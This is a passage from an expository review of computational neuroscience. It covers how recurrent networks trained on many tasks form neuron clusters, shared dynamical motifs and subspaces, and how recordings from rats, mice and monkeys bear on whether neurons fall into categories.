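| Copy | 4, 3, 6, 5, 1, 3 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Reverse | 3, 1, 5, 6, 3, 4 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Interleave | 4, 3, 3, 1, 6, 5 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Sort | 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Sorting depends only on which digits occur and how often, and a code without positions did nearly as well as any other. The same code failed completely on the other three tasks, which depend on order. Counting from both ends fits well partly because it is the most flexible scheme, with 21 position labels for sequences of up to six digits, compared with six labels for counting from one end. Comparing counting from the left with counting from the right is therefore more informative. Positions counted from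 the left fit better for networks that copied the sequence, and positions counted from the right fit better for networks that reversed it. Networks that interleaved, taking digits alternately from the two ends, needed both.

None of these tasks has a context cue, so the switch between position codes came from a change in what the answer depended on. Feedforward networks show a similar effect. Krishnagopal (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation*, trained image classifiers on the same pictures to output either an object's size, its horizontal position or its vertical position, and each network's code became most sensitive to the property it was trained to output.

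The size of the network also matters. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained networks of 48 to 1,024 gated units to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols from a set of 30. All of the networks reached at least 95 percent accuracy. The researchers then searched for a separate subspace for each position. They tested each subspace by replacing its activity with activity from another sequence and checking whether the network repeated that sequence's symbol at that position.

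This worked every time in networks of 1,024 units and 91 percent of the time in networks of 512 units, but never in networks of 48 or 64 units. These small networks stored each symbol along the same direction whatever its position, and encoded position by strength, with later symbols stored more faintly. If the strengths are 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the sequence A, B, C is stored as A + 0.1B + 0.01C, which is mostly A. The network outputs A, receives it back as its next input and subtracts it, which leaves B as the strongest symbol. When the researchers replaced symbols by adding and subtracting vectors of the right size, the small networks gave the expected sequence 83 to 87 percent of the time.

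A separate direction for each combination of 30 symbols and nine positions would take 270 directions, far more than 64 units can provide, whereas the code based on size needs only 30. McCoy and colleagues used ten digits and six positions, or 60 combinations, in networks with 60 units, so their networks had more room to give each combination its own direction.

The size-based replacement also worked about 95 percent of the time in the large networks, although these had a separate subspace for each position. A successful intervention of this kind is therefore not enough to identify the code. The gates gave clearer evidence. In a large network, different units abruptly stopped taking in new symbols at different positions, while in a small one all the gates closed gradually together.

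## One network trained on many tasks

Johnston and Fusi's feedforward networks made up to 20 classifications of one stimulus at once. A recurrent network can also learn tasks that differ in timing and computation, with a cue on each trial to indicate which task to do. In 2019, a team led from New York University trained single networks of 256 neurons on 20 such tasks in random order, each with its own cue line. The tasks included perceptual decisions, comparisons across a delay, context-dependent decisions and several matching tasks. The network had to respond in the direction of the stimulus in "pro" tasks and in the opposite direction in "anti" tasks, so the same stimulus often called for different responses.

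### Clusters of neurons in a 20-task network

To find out which neurons took part in which task, the team ran the trained network without noise and measured each neuron's *task variance*, which is how much its response varied across the stimuli of a task. A neuron that responds identically to every stimulus in a task has zero task variance for that task and carries no information about the stimulus. The team scaled each neuron's 20 task variances, one per task, so that the largest was 1. The neurons fell into about 15 clusters, each active in its own subset of tasks.

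The team then silenced the clusters one at a time, which impaired performance on some families of tasks but not others. One cluster specialised in the anti tasks, and two others in decisions about the network's two kinds of stimuli. A fourth was active both in ordinary perceptual decisions and in comparisons across a delay. The clusters therefore seem to have formed around computations that several tasks share.

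To compare two tasks $A$ and $B$, the team calculated each neuron's *fractional task variance* from its task variances $V_i(A)$ and $V_i(B)$:

$$\mathrm{FTV}_i(A,B) = \frac{V_i(A)-V_i(B)}{V_i(A)+V_i(B)}.$$

A neuron that varies only in task $A$ scores +1, and one that varies only in task $B$ scores −1. A neuron with a variance of 3 in task $A$ and 1 in task $B$ scores 0.5. When the two tasks were an anti task and a perceptual decision task, most neurons scored near +1 or −1.

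For the two versions of the context-dependent decision task, the scores had three peaks, one at each end and one at zero. Silencing the neurons at one end ruined performance in one context and left the other tasks intact, while silencing the neurons in the middle impaired all the decision tasks. This happened because the cue for each context inhibited the neurons that served the other context, the two groups inhibited each other, and both excited the middle group. This resembles the solution with three working populations that Dubreuil and colleagues found, in which the cue gates two input groups and does not affect the memory, except that here the groups can be seen in the responses of single neurons.

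Training order also affected the groups. The team trained some networks on one task after another, using a method that limits changes to the connections that matter for earlier tasks. In those networks, most neurons took part about equally in both contexts, and only small peaks remained at the two ends.

### Why the activation function matters

The team trained 256 networks to see what the clusters depended on. They combined four activation functions, two architectures, two kinds of initial weights, and four strengths each of a penalty on large weights and a penalty on high activity. The activation function made the most difference. More than 80 percent of the networks with $[x]_+$ or its smooth version, softplus, had more than five clusters. About 80 percent of those with the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), or with a tanh cut off at zero, had only two, the fewest that the clustering method allowed.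 No ordinary recurrent network with either kind of tanh learned all 20 tasks, so the tanh results came only from networks with learned gates.

The team could not explain the effect. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) suggest in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* that computations that might interfere with each other have to occupy perpendicular subspaces. If firing rates cannot be negative and training penalizes activity, these subspaces tend to line up with single neurons.

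Whether rates can be negative affects which activity patterns can be perpendicular. Two patterns are perpendicular if the products of their rates, summed over all neurons, equal zero. If no rate is negative, no product is negative, so the sum is zero only if every neuron is silent in at least one of the two patterns. Tanh allows negative rates, so the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular even though both neurons are active in both.

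Neurons with non-negative rates can partly separate two tasks by adding a constant to their rates. Suppose two neurons have rates $(1+x,\ 1+x)$ in one task and $(1+y,\ 1-y)$ in the other. The changes in activity are perpendicular, but in the second task the two rates always add up to 2, so a readout that adds them to recover $x$ receives a constant unwanted signal. The constant also uses energy, as in Dorrell and colleagues' theory. Giving each task its own neuron avoids both problems.

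Some of the evidence does not fit this explanation well. The tanh cut off at zero never produces negative rates, yet in the 2019 experiment it gave as few clusters as the ordinary tanh. Driscoll and colleagues found that all their networks with non-negative activation functions, including this one, had many neurons that barely varied in many parts of the tasks, while their tanh networks did not. The two experiments used different tasks and measures of structure, which may account for some of the disagreement. The penalty on activity may also matter less than the explanation implies. In the 2019 experiment, varying the penalty from zero upwards affected the number of clusters much less than changing the activation function did.

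### Fixed points and the motifs that tasks share

Task variance shows which neurons are busy during a task but not what they compute. Driscoll and colleagues studied the computations themselves in networks trained on 15 of the tasks. Within one period of a trial, such as the stimulus, the memory delay or the response, the inputs are constant apart from noise. The network then has a set of *fixed points*, states at which its activity stops changing. If $f(h,u)$ is the activity that follows activity $h$ under input $u$, a fixed point is a state where $h = f(h,u)$. The researchers found such states by having a computer adjust $h$ to make

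$$q = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert h - f(h,u)\rVert^2$$

as small as possible. They also accepted points where $q$ was small but not zero, because activity that drifts slowly enough is effectively at rest for the duration of a trial.

Near a fixed point, the network behaves almost linearly, and the eigenvalues of the linear approximation describe how a small disturbance changes from one time step to the next. Disturbances shrink along directions with an eigenvalue below 1, grow along directions with an eigenvalue above 1, and persist along directions with an eigenvalue of about 1, which is useful for memory.

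When the input changes, the fixed points move. A network with a single variable shows the two things that can happen:

$$\tau\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + \tanh(2x+u).$$

With $u = 0$, there are stable fixed points at $x = \pm 0.96$ and an unstable one at 0. If $u$ rises gradually to 0.4, the stable points shift to 0.98 and −0.87 and the unstable one to −0.43, but all three remain. If $u$ rises further, the lower stable point and the unstable point meet at $u \approx 0.53$ and disappear. Such a qualitative change is called a *bifurcation*.

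Driscoll and colleagues did the same with the cues for two tasks. They blended the inputs as $(1-\alpha)u_1 + \alpha u_2$, raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and found the fixed points at every step. Training had not included the intermediate inputs. If the fixed point nearest to the network's activity moved smoothly and kept its stability, they concluded that both tasks used the same *dynamical motif*, a pattern of dynamics that carries out one computation. They took a bifurcation to mean that the motifs were different.

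In one task, the network had to remember a direction and respond in it after a delay. During the delay, its activity settled on a ring of fixed points, one for each direction. The researchers call this a ring attractor because nearby activity returns to it. The ring was perpendicular to the readout weights, so the network could hold the direction without responding. At the signal to respond, the ring tilted towards the readout weights and the output followed the remembered direction. The fixed points formed a ring at every input between those of the delay and response periods, so the network used one motif for both memory and response.

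A network trained on both the pro and anti versions of this task used a single ring for both. The tasks differed only during the stimulus, when the cue placed the activity on one side or the other of an unstable fixed point, which sent it towards different places on the ring. The researchers suspected that small networks might share motifs to save neurons, so they also trained much larger networks without noise, and found that these shared motifs too.

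In the 15-task networks, whether tasks shared dynamical motifs depended on the computation they required. Two tasks required the network to judge whether a pair of directions fell in the same category. They shared an unstable fixed point at the category boundary, which pushed activity to one side or the other, and two stable fixed points that held the category in memory. A delayed anti task and an immediate pro task shared no motif during the stimulus. When the researchers gradually changed the cue from one of these two tasks to the other, the relevant fixed point jumped to a new place partway through and changed its stability.

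A bifurcation along one path between two inputs does not prove that the two motifs are different, because another path might avoid it. In the one-variable example, the straight path is the only one, but a network with 20 inputs has many. Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge that their method can show that tasks share a motif but not that they don't.

### Removing a motif and reusing one

The researchers then silenced clusters of neurons and recomputed the fixed points. When they silenced the cluster most active during delayed responses, the ring no longer tilted towards the readout weights at the signal to respond, and performance fell on the tasks with delayed responses. The fixed points during the stimulus period of the same trials hardly moved. Silencing a cluster that was active in anti tasks left the fixed points of a pro task almost unchanged. The damage was selective because each cluster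 supported a particular set of fixed points.

The match between clusters and motifs is approximate. The researchers had to choose a threshold for dividing neurons into clusters, and in two of their six examples they silenced two adjacent clusters together to remove one motif.

Shared motifs also made new tasks easier to learn. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on every task except the anti memory task, then froze all the weights and trained only a new cue input, with one weight per neuron. The networks learned the missing task quickly. Pretraining on just two tasks, a delayed anti task and a pro memory task, worked about as well because together they contain both motifs the new task needs. Networks that had never learned an anti task took much longer, and some failed.

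The 2019 team had found something similar without any further training. They added the cue for the anti task to the cue for a delayed pro task, then subtracted the cue for an immediate pro task. Given this combined cue, their network performed the delayed anti task well. The same arithmetic failed for the matching tasks. Driscoll and colleagues found that two matching tasks used motifs of their own, and that networks learned them less well when only the cue input could change. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* describes a way to look for this kind of reuse in the brain, using two monkeys that switched between three related tasks.

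### One position code for each hidden context

Networks can also perform the same computation in two contexts while keeping track of the current one. Low, Giocomo and Williams (2023), in *Remapping in a recurrent neural network model of navigation and context inference*, trained networks of 248 neurons with the activation function $[x]_+$ to estimate position on a circular track from velocity. At random times, a brief cue signaled a switch between two contexts, and the networks had to report the current context as well as the position. After 300 time steps, the position estimate was off by about 8 degrees on average, and the reported context was always correct.

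The activity formed two rings, one for each context, and each point on a ring represented a position on the track. The direction that separated the rings was perpendicular to the directions that encoded position, so a change of context did not disturb the position estimate. Many neurons were active in both contexts but changed their firing rate or preferred position between them.

The task required two rings, but it did not require them to line up. Let $x_p^{(1)}$ and $x_p^{(2)}$ be the activity at position $p$ in the two contexts, and let $W$ be the position readout, a matrix with two rows. The estimate is the same in both contexts as long as

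$$W x_p^{(1)} = W x_p^{(2)}.$$

This fixes only two of the 248 dimensions. In the other 246, the difference between the two patterns could be anything at each position. In all 15 networks, the difference was nearly the same at every position, so one ring was close to a shifted copy of the other. Low and colleagues suggest this is because the cue input can add a constant shift in a single time step, whereas a shift that depended on position would need several steps of recurrent processing.

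They also located 988 fixed points in one of the networks. About 60 percent lay on the two rings, where activity could move along the ring without growing or decaying. The rest formed a third ring between them and were unstable in the direction that separated the contexts. Activity that a cue pushes past the middle ring therefore moves to the ring on the other side, at about the same position.

The same arrangement appeared in harder versions of the task. Networks that tracked position in two dimensions formed two aligned doughnut shapes, and networks with three contexts formed three aligned rings at the corners of an equilateral triangle. A given velocity changes the position in the same way in every context, so the position computations do not need to be separate. This is probably why these networks did not develop separate neurons for each context, even though their activation function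 favours separate groups in networks trained on many tasks.

### Separate neurons, rotated subspaces and linear maps

Driscoll and colleagues found that similar parts of tasks resembled one another in tanh networks much as they did in the other networks. They concluded that the tanh networks contained similar clusters that did not line up with single neurons. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* tests this by damaging ordinary recurrent networks of 256 neurons, trained on 11 of the tasks with either softplus or tanh. Networks with either function exceeded 95 percent accuracy on every task. Because these networks are not gated, the comparison does not depend on gating, unlike the one from 2019.

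For a pair of tasks $A$ and $B$, the researchers multiplied the activity $h$ by a matrix $Q$ and divided the result into three blocks, one for each task and one for everything else:

$$Qh = (z_A,\ z_B,\ z_{rest}).$$

They chose $Q$ so that a linear readout of $z_A$ alone could perform task $A$, and likewise for $z_B$ and task $B$. They did this under three rules of increasing freedom:

- $Q$ may only reorder the neurons, so each block is a set of neurons.
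- $Q$ may rotate the activity, so each block is a subspace, and the subspaces are perpendicular.
- $Q$ may be any invertible linear map that does not stretch some directions too much more than others, so the subspaces can meet at an angle.

Every reordering is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, and every rotation is an invertible linear map. The first two rules correspond roughly to what Johnston and Fusi call explicit and implicit modularity.

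The researchers then ran the network on new trials. At every time step they set one block to zero, converted the result back into the activity of neurons, and let the network continue. If removing $z_A$ damages task $A$ but not task $B$, and removing $z_B$ does the reverse, the result is a double dissociation, which neurologists use as evidence that two functions depend on different parts of the brain. The *double-dissociation index* measures its strength:

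$$\mathrm{DDI} = \max\left(\min(\Delta_A^{sel}, \Delta_B^{sel}) - \max(\Delta_A^{col}, \Delta_B^{col}),\ 0\right).$$

$\Delta^{sel}$ is the loss of accuracy on a task when its own block is missing, and $\Delta^{col}$ is the loss when the other task's block is missing. The index compares the smaller of the two $\Delta^{sel}$ values with the larger of the two $\Delta^{col}$ values, so a good value for one task cannot offset a bad value for the other.

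The researchers applied all three rules to two tasks that share no computation, an anti task and a decision about which of two stimuli is stronger.

| Activation function | Sets of neurons | Rotated subspaces | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

Choosing sets of neurons by their fractional task variance gave the tanh network a score of zero, and a search for better sets raised it only to 0.08. In the softplus network, 74 percent of the neurons were strongly specialised for one of the two tasks, compared with 30 percent in the tanh network. The softplus network scored slightly lower with the linear map than with rotation, although the linear map has more freedom, so the search evidently does not always find the best map. The scores are therefore better read as lower bounds on the separation that each rule allows.

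The researchers also tried pairs of related tasks. The table shows the highest score among the linear maps they fitted, across all block sizes and limits on stretching.

| Tasks compared with choosing the stronger stimulus | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Responding opposite to a stimulus | 0.704 | 0.472 |
| Choosing the stronger stimulus across a delay | 0.052 | 0.000 |
| Choosing the stronger stimulus of the kind the cue selects | 0.048 | 0.002 |

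The tasks therefore determine which computations a network shares and which it separates, and the activation function determines whether the separated computations use different neurons. Related tasks score low partly because of how the index is defined. Choosing across a delay requires everything that choosing without a delay does, so any damage to the comparison hurts both tasks, and no double dissociation is possible.

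### Whether the network uses the separation

A linear map is so flexible that it might separate variables the network itself does not keep apart. Suppose that motion evidence moves the activity of two neurons along (1, 0) and colour evidence moves it along (1, 1). No rotation can align these directions with separate axes, because they are 45 degrees apart. But a linear map can split every state into an amount of (1, 0) and an amount of (1, 1), and set either amount to zero without changing the other. This works for any two directions that are not parallel, however close they are, so the existence of such a map is weak evidence of how the network works.

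Removing a block is a stronger test of the map, because a separation that the network does not use should not affect its behaviour. In ten tanh networks trained only on the context-dependent decision task, one direction of activity was fitted to the strength of the motion evidence and another to the colour evidence. The two directions were almost perpendicular and accounted for 77 and 76 percent of the variance in the evidence. Removing either one at every time step changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the networks did not depend on these directions even though they represented the evidence along them.

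The linear maps did find blocks on which the networks depended, whereas reordering and rotation gave scores near zero for every block size.

| Part removed | Accuracy in the motion context | Accuracy in the colour context |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion block | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour block | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Everything else | 72.4% | 72.0% |

These averages give intended losses of 36.4 and 31.4 points and a largest unintended loss of 3.6 points, so the index is about 0.28. That is high for this task, because guessing between two possible answers is right half the time. A network that starts at 87.2 percent can therefore lose only about 37 points, and the index cannot go much above 0.37.

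The researchers also checked whether the freedom of the map alone could produce such a result. For each network, they tried 100 random maps that stretched exactly as much as the fitted map, and the average index was 0.0009. The average was 0.010 for maps fitted to shuffled answers and 0.261 for maps fitted to the true answers. These controls matter because the researchers had kept whichever version of each map came closest to a dissociation during fitting.

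Removing a block is an imperfect test because setting it to zero at every step can push the network into states it never visits on its own, which may cause some of the errors. If removing a block lowers accuracy in only one context, the network needs those directions for that context and not for the other, but the two contexts can still share much of the computation. Removing everything outside the two blocks lowered accuracy by about 15 points in both contexts, so the shared part is substantial.

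The near-zero scores for sets of neurons do not rule out the two gated groups that Dubreuil and colleagues describe, either. The largest set the researchers tried had 50 of the 256 neurons, whereas two equal groups would have 128 each. The researchers also chose neurons by how well a readout of their activity performed the task, which need not pick out neurons whose gains rise and fall together. Testing for the gated groups would require sorting the neurons by their connections or by how their gains change with the cue, then silencing a whole group at once.

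## What recordings from brains show

Researchers can sort the neurons of a trained network by their connections and silence any group. In animals, they usually know only how some of the neurons responded. Two recording studies in rats had opposite results on whether neurons form groups. Márton and colleagues used trained networks to argue that the choice of task explains the difference.

### Two answers from rats

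In *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014) recorded from the posterior parietal cortex of rats making the two-sense decision about flashes and clicks. This area receives signals from several senses. If some neurons signalled only the choice and others only the sense that supplied the evidence, the response profiles would cluster around a few directions. The researchers devised a test for such clustering, a precursor of the ePAIRS test, and found no categories. Preferences for task variables and the time courses of the responses varied across neurons as if at random.

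Raposo and colleagues report that the population as a whole was still organised. Its activity occupied different dimensions while the rat was deciding and while it was moving, so the same neurons could serve both stages. In *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026) separated two stages in monkeys, which signalled the end of a decision with one eye movement and later reported its content with another. They also found distinct representations in parietal cortex that worked together.

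Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*, recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal area involved in judging value. Their rats performed an odour task that combined a perceptual judgement with a choice between rewards. They clustered the neurons by response profile, without specifying which variables to look for, and found distinct groups. They also tested for grouping with ePAIRS, their adaptation of the parietal test. They then fitted a simple model of choice to the rats' behaviour. Each group's profile matched a single variable in the model, such as decision confidence, the estimated probability that the choice just made is correct. An earlier draft by Hirokawa, Vaughan and Kepecs, *Categorical representations of decision-variables in orbitofrontal cortex*, also lists reward size and integrated value,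 which combines reward size with the chance of getting the reward.

### Does the odour task need a flexible mapping?

The decision task that combines two senses fits the proposal that the task determines whether neurons form categories. A weighted sum of the inputs is enough to solve it, the networks of Dubreuil and colleagues needed only one population for it, and the rats' parietal neurons formed no categories. The odour task fits the proposal only if it requires a flexible input-output mapping, which is doubtful.

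Let $p$ be the probability, judged from the odour, that the right side is correct, and let $R_{right}$ and $R_{left}$ be the rewards for a correct choice on each side. The right side is the better choice when

$$p\,R_{right} > (1-p)\,R_{left}, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{R_{right}}{R_{left}} > 0.$$

With $p = 0.6$ and twice as much reward on the left, the sum is 0.41 − 0.69 = −0.28, and the rat should go left. With twice as much reward on the right, the sum is 0.41 + 0.69 = 1.10, and the rat should go right. The correct response to the same odour changes with the rewards, but a weighted sum of two quantities always gives it. Changing the rewards moves the boundary between left and right without reversing what the odour means, so the XOR problem does not arise.

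Monkeys seem to solve a similar problem in this way. *The geometry of context-dependent biased decisions during learning* (Nogueira, Esteki and colleagues, preprint, January 2026) describes recordings from the lateral prefrontal cortex of macaques judging the direction of motion. Rewards favoured leftward choices for a while, then switched without warning to favour rightward ones. In each reward context, activity lay along a curve that followed the accumulated evidence. A change of context shifted the whole curve, mainly along the direction that encoded the evidence, so one fixed linear readout produced the correct bias in both contexts. Recurrent networks that the researchers trained on the task showed the same shifts.

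Confidence is harder to compute than choice. If evidence and choice are each +1 for right and −1 for left, confidence is high when they agree and low when they differ, which is the XOR problem again. An area that computes confidence must therefore mix evidence and choice nonlinearly, even if a weighted sum determines the choice. Dubreuil and colleagues did not train networks to report confidence, so their results do not show whether doing so would require several populations.

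### Area, cell type and statistical method

The two rat studies also recorded from different brain areas, and other recordings from orbitofrontal cortex have found groups too. In *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex*, Onken, Xie and colleagues (2019) sorted neurons recorded from monkeys during economic choices, once by their responses alone and once by the variable that best explained each neuron. They measured how well the two sortings agreed and concluded that the code was categorical. In *Subpopulations of neurons in lOFC encode previous and current rewards*, rats chose between two offers whose reward sizes and probabilities they knew. Two independent clustering methods each divided the neurons into five groups, but only two of the groups were clearly the same under both methods. Comparing two offers by value requires only a weighted sum, so these results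 suggest that the brain area matters more than whether the mapping is flexible.

Cell type may matter as well. Hirokawa and colleagues identified the orbitofrontal neurons that send their output to the striatum, a deep brain structure that helps select actions. These neurons carried a sustained signal for one variable, integrated value, and according to Medical Xpress' *Key mystery about how the brain produces cognition is finally understood* (2019), they became more active when the expected reward was low. They share both an output connection and a response, which recordings seldom reveal. A study that pools all the cells in an area could miss such a group.

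Noise in the estimated coefficients can also hide groups of neurons. Suppose that half the neurons in an area have coefficients near +1 for some variable and the other half have coefficients near −1, with a standard deviation of 0.3 within each half. Without noise, the two groups are easy to tell apart. If estimating the coefficients from a limited number of trials adds an error with a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation within each group grows to √(0.09 + 1) ≈ 1.04. Two equal bell curves merge into a single peak when their centres are less than two standard deviations apart. Here the centres are 2 apart and two standard deviations are 2.09, so the estimates form a single peak even though the neurons form two groups.

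The choice of electrode can cause the opposite error. In The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, the statistician Liam Paninski points out that studies reporting specialised neurons typically lower a single electrode into the brain, which can miss quieter neighbours that respond to many things. Khosla, Benna and colleagues (2026), in *GAC update*, also attribute contradictory findings about the neural code partly to inconsistent definitions.

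### The same test in 43 areas

One way to remove these differences is to compare recordings from many areas in one species during one task. In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Lorenzo Posani, Shuqi Wang and colleagues analysed public recordings of 13,733 neurons from 43 areas of the mouse cortex. The mice saw an image on the left or right of a screen and turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. The image appeared on the left in 80 percent of trials in some blocks, and on the right in 80 percent of trials in others.

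The researchers described each neuron by its sensitivity to eight variables, including the side and contrast of the image, the choice, the outcome and the type of block. They used k-means to sort each area's neurons into clusters, then calculated a silhouette score for each neuron. The score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is the neuron's distance from its own cluster and $b$ is its distance from the nearest other cluster. A neuron with $a = 1$ and $b = 3$ scores 0.67, and one halfway between two clusters scores 0. Because k-means divides any set of points into clusters, even when there are no distinct groups, the researchers compared the scores with those of artificial neurons drawn from a single Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance.

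Only a few areas, all primary sensory, had clearer clusters than the artificial data. In the other areas, the neurons formed a single diverse cloud. But in every area, a linear readout of the activity could make more than 90 percent of the possible classifications.

This task also has a fixed mapping. Each side's likelihood depends on the type of block, and the mouse can add this expectation to the visual evidence, which matters when the image is faint. An 80 to 20 expectation is worth log 4 ≈ 1.39 on the scale used for the odour task. The task-based proposal therefore predicts a single population in every area, and most areas fit this prediction. The sensory areas have separate groups instead, but these may reflect how neurons respond to the senses in general, which the mice would not have had to learn for this task.

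The orbitofrontal results are harder to reconcile. The 43 areas include several parts of mouse orbitofrontal cortex, and none of these showed groups, so recording from orbitofrontal cortex does not guarantee finding them. The studies differ in species, tasks and variables. Posani and colleagues' eight variables did not include confidence or integrated value, so their analysis would not identify neurons specialised for either. Their model also explained only 16 percent of the variance in single neurons' activity on average, so there could be groups in the activity it did not explain.

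When the researchers pooled neurons from different areas, clusters did appear, and they reflected the large-scale organisation of the cortex. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, Posani compares this to a map of voters, in which regions lean one way but every neighbourhood has a mix of opinions. *Neural activity profiles reveal overlapping, intermingled subpopulations spanning area borders* describes a similar pattern in five areas of the mouse sensorimotor cortex. Each area's neurons had nearly the full range of response profiles, but the most common profiles differed between areas. Recordings that straddle a border between areas could therefore contain groups that neither area has on its own.

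Posani and colleagues published *Rarely categorical and highly separable* in *Nature* in July 2026. According to the Zuckerman Institute, they still want to test whether neurons behave more like specialists on other tasks. Recordings made with a single fixed input-output mapping cannot show how a flexible mapping would affect the same neurons.

### Auditory cortex during a context-dependent task

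*Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating*, by Joao Barbosa, Srdjan Ostojic and colleagues, reports on recordings from rats doing a flexible task. The rats heard a high or low warble from both speakers and, at the same time, a noise from the left or right speaker. In some blocks of trials they had to respond to the location of the noise, and in others to the pitch of the warble. After a high warble and a noise on the left, for example, a rat had to lick the left port in a location block and hold still in a pitch block.

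The researchers trained a rank-one network on a similar task and applied the resampling test to it. New connections drawn from one or two populations did not restore its performance, but connections drawn from three did. Two of the populations each passed on the relevant sound in one context, and the third did not do so in either context. As in the networks of Dubreuil and colleagues, the cue worked by changing gains. In the context where a population was not needed, its neurons fired more but responded less to sounds.

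Recordings from outside the cell show firing rates, but not connections or gains. In the network, each of the two gated populations fired less before the sound in the context where it was needed, so the researchers sorted 130 neurons from the rats' primary auditory cortex by the context in which each fired less before the sound. They then tested whether each group's response to the sounds shifted the output differently in the two contexts, and compared the result with that of randomly chosen groups.

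| Group | Neurons | Context in which the neurons fired less before the sound | Context-dependent gating, compared with random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 48 | Location | Stronger ($p$ = 0.03) |
| Pitch | 36 | Pitch | Stronger ($p$ = 0.004) |
| Neither | 46 | No clear difference | No clear difference ($p$ > 0.25) |

The location group passed on the relevant sound in the location context and the pitch group did so in the pitch context, as in the network. The sorting is weak evidence for separate groups, because neurons whose preference for context varied smoothly would also split into three sets if divided at a threshold. The neurons' responses to the sound are stronger evidence, because the researchers had sorted them by their activity before it. Even so, the pitch group's gating was not significantly stronger than that of the unsorted remainder ($p$ < 0.075).

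The two groups of neurons did not differ in which sounds they preferred. Neurons in both groups responded to mixtures of pitch and location, so clustering them by their responses to sounds alone might not have revealed the groups. This supports Ostojic and Fusi's view that a flexible computation can depend on groups that are hard to see in the neurons' responses.

In the rats' medial prefrontal cortex, by contrast, the researchers found signals for the context and the relevant sound but not the irrelevant one, and sorting the neurons in the same way revealed no robust gating. A single population seemed to describe this area well. If the auditory cortex has already selected the relevant sound, the prefrontal cortex only has to apply a fixed mapping from that sound to a response. A flexible task may therefore require groups of neurons in some of the areas involved but not all. To show that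 this division of labour can work, the researchers built a network of two connected areas in which the prefrontal cortex stores the context and sends it to the auditory cortex. They set the connections by hand, so the network does not show that the rats' brains are wired this way. It also does not explain why Mante and colleagues found strong signals for the irrelevant stimulus in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys.

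### Monkeys learning an exclusive-or rule

Most recordings come from animals that already know the task. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) recorded from two macaques starting on the first day they saw the task. On each trial, a blue or green circle appeared, followed by a square or a diamond. Blue with a square and green with a diamond brought a reward, and the other two pairs did not. The monkeys only had to keep their gaze still, but as they learned, they broke off more and more of the unrewarded trials.

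The researchers recorded 376 neurons in lateral prefrontal cortex over several weeks and divided the sessions into four stages. They coded colour $c$ and shape $s$ each as +1 or −1, and fitted each neuron's firing rate with a weighted sum of $c$, $s$ and the product $c \times s$.

They compared the coefficients with two idealised populations. In the random population, the three coefficients are equally variable and unrelated, so the neurons form a round cloud. In the minimal population, only the coefficient of $c \times s$ differs from zero, and this product is all the monkey needs to predict the reward.

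In the first stage, the researchers could not distinguish the neurons from the random population. By the fourth stage, the neurons had become significantly more like the minimal population. A decoder could read colour, shape and width, which never mattered, less accurately than before. It could still read the combination of colour and shape that predicted reward as accurately as at the start. Colour, shape and width together give eight conditions, which can be split into two sets of four in 35 ways, and the decoder's average accuracy over all 35 splits also fell.

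The code for the same flexible rule was thus unstructured early in learning and task-specific later. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that the prefrontal cortex first solves a new task with its existing random mixtures, much as a reservoir does, and refines its local connections over a longer period. This resembles a shift from lazy to rich learning, though they did not measure connections. They also moved the electrodes before every session to reach new cells, so they compared different samples of neurons and could not track changes in individual ones.

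Saving energy may be part of the reason for the change. When the researchers trained feedforward networks of 400 neurons with a strong penalty on activity, the networks reached the minimal pattern, while those trained without the penalty kept random mixtures. But these networks received $c \times s$ as a ready-made input, so the result shows why a code might drop unneeded information, but not how a brain computes the combination.

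A population with a minimal code has no subpopulations as the ePAIRS test defines them. Its neurons lie along a single line, and a Gaussian cloud confined to that line would look identical. The researchers saw structure because they compared the neurons with a round cloud. A code can therefore be highly specific to a task without dividing its neurons into groups.

Two further results make it less likely that the change merely reflected the expectation of a reward. The researchers reanalysed recordings from four other monkeys before and after they learned a match-to-sample task, in which both correct answers brought a reward, and again the code moved towards the minimal pattern. They also taught the first two monkeys the same rule with two new colours, pink and khaki. At first, a neuron's preference between blue and green was only weakly related to its preference between the new colours (a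 correlation of −0.15), but by the last stage the correlation was 0.37. They measured both preferences before the shape appeared, when the monkey could not yet know whether a reward would follow.

### Connections and training history

Shared directions of activity are easier to find in recordings than groups of neurons. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, published in *Nature* in November 2025, reports on monkeys that switched between three related tasks. They sorted images by shape in one task and by colour in the other two, which used different pairs of eye movements as responses. The researchers found that the same subspaces carried information about stimulus features and movements in several tasks. During each task, activity passed from the relevant sensory subspace to the relevant motor subspace. After an unannounced switch, the monkeys gradually updated their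 belief about which task they were doing and engaged the subspaces accordingly. This resembles the reuse of motifs in networks trained on many tasks. But a subspace may involve every neuron, so the result is compatible with both separate groups of neurons and a single mixed population.

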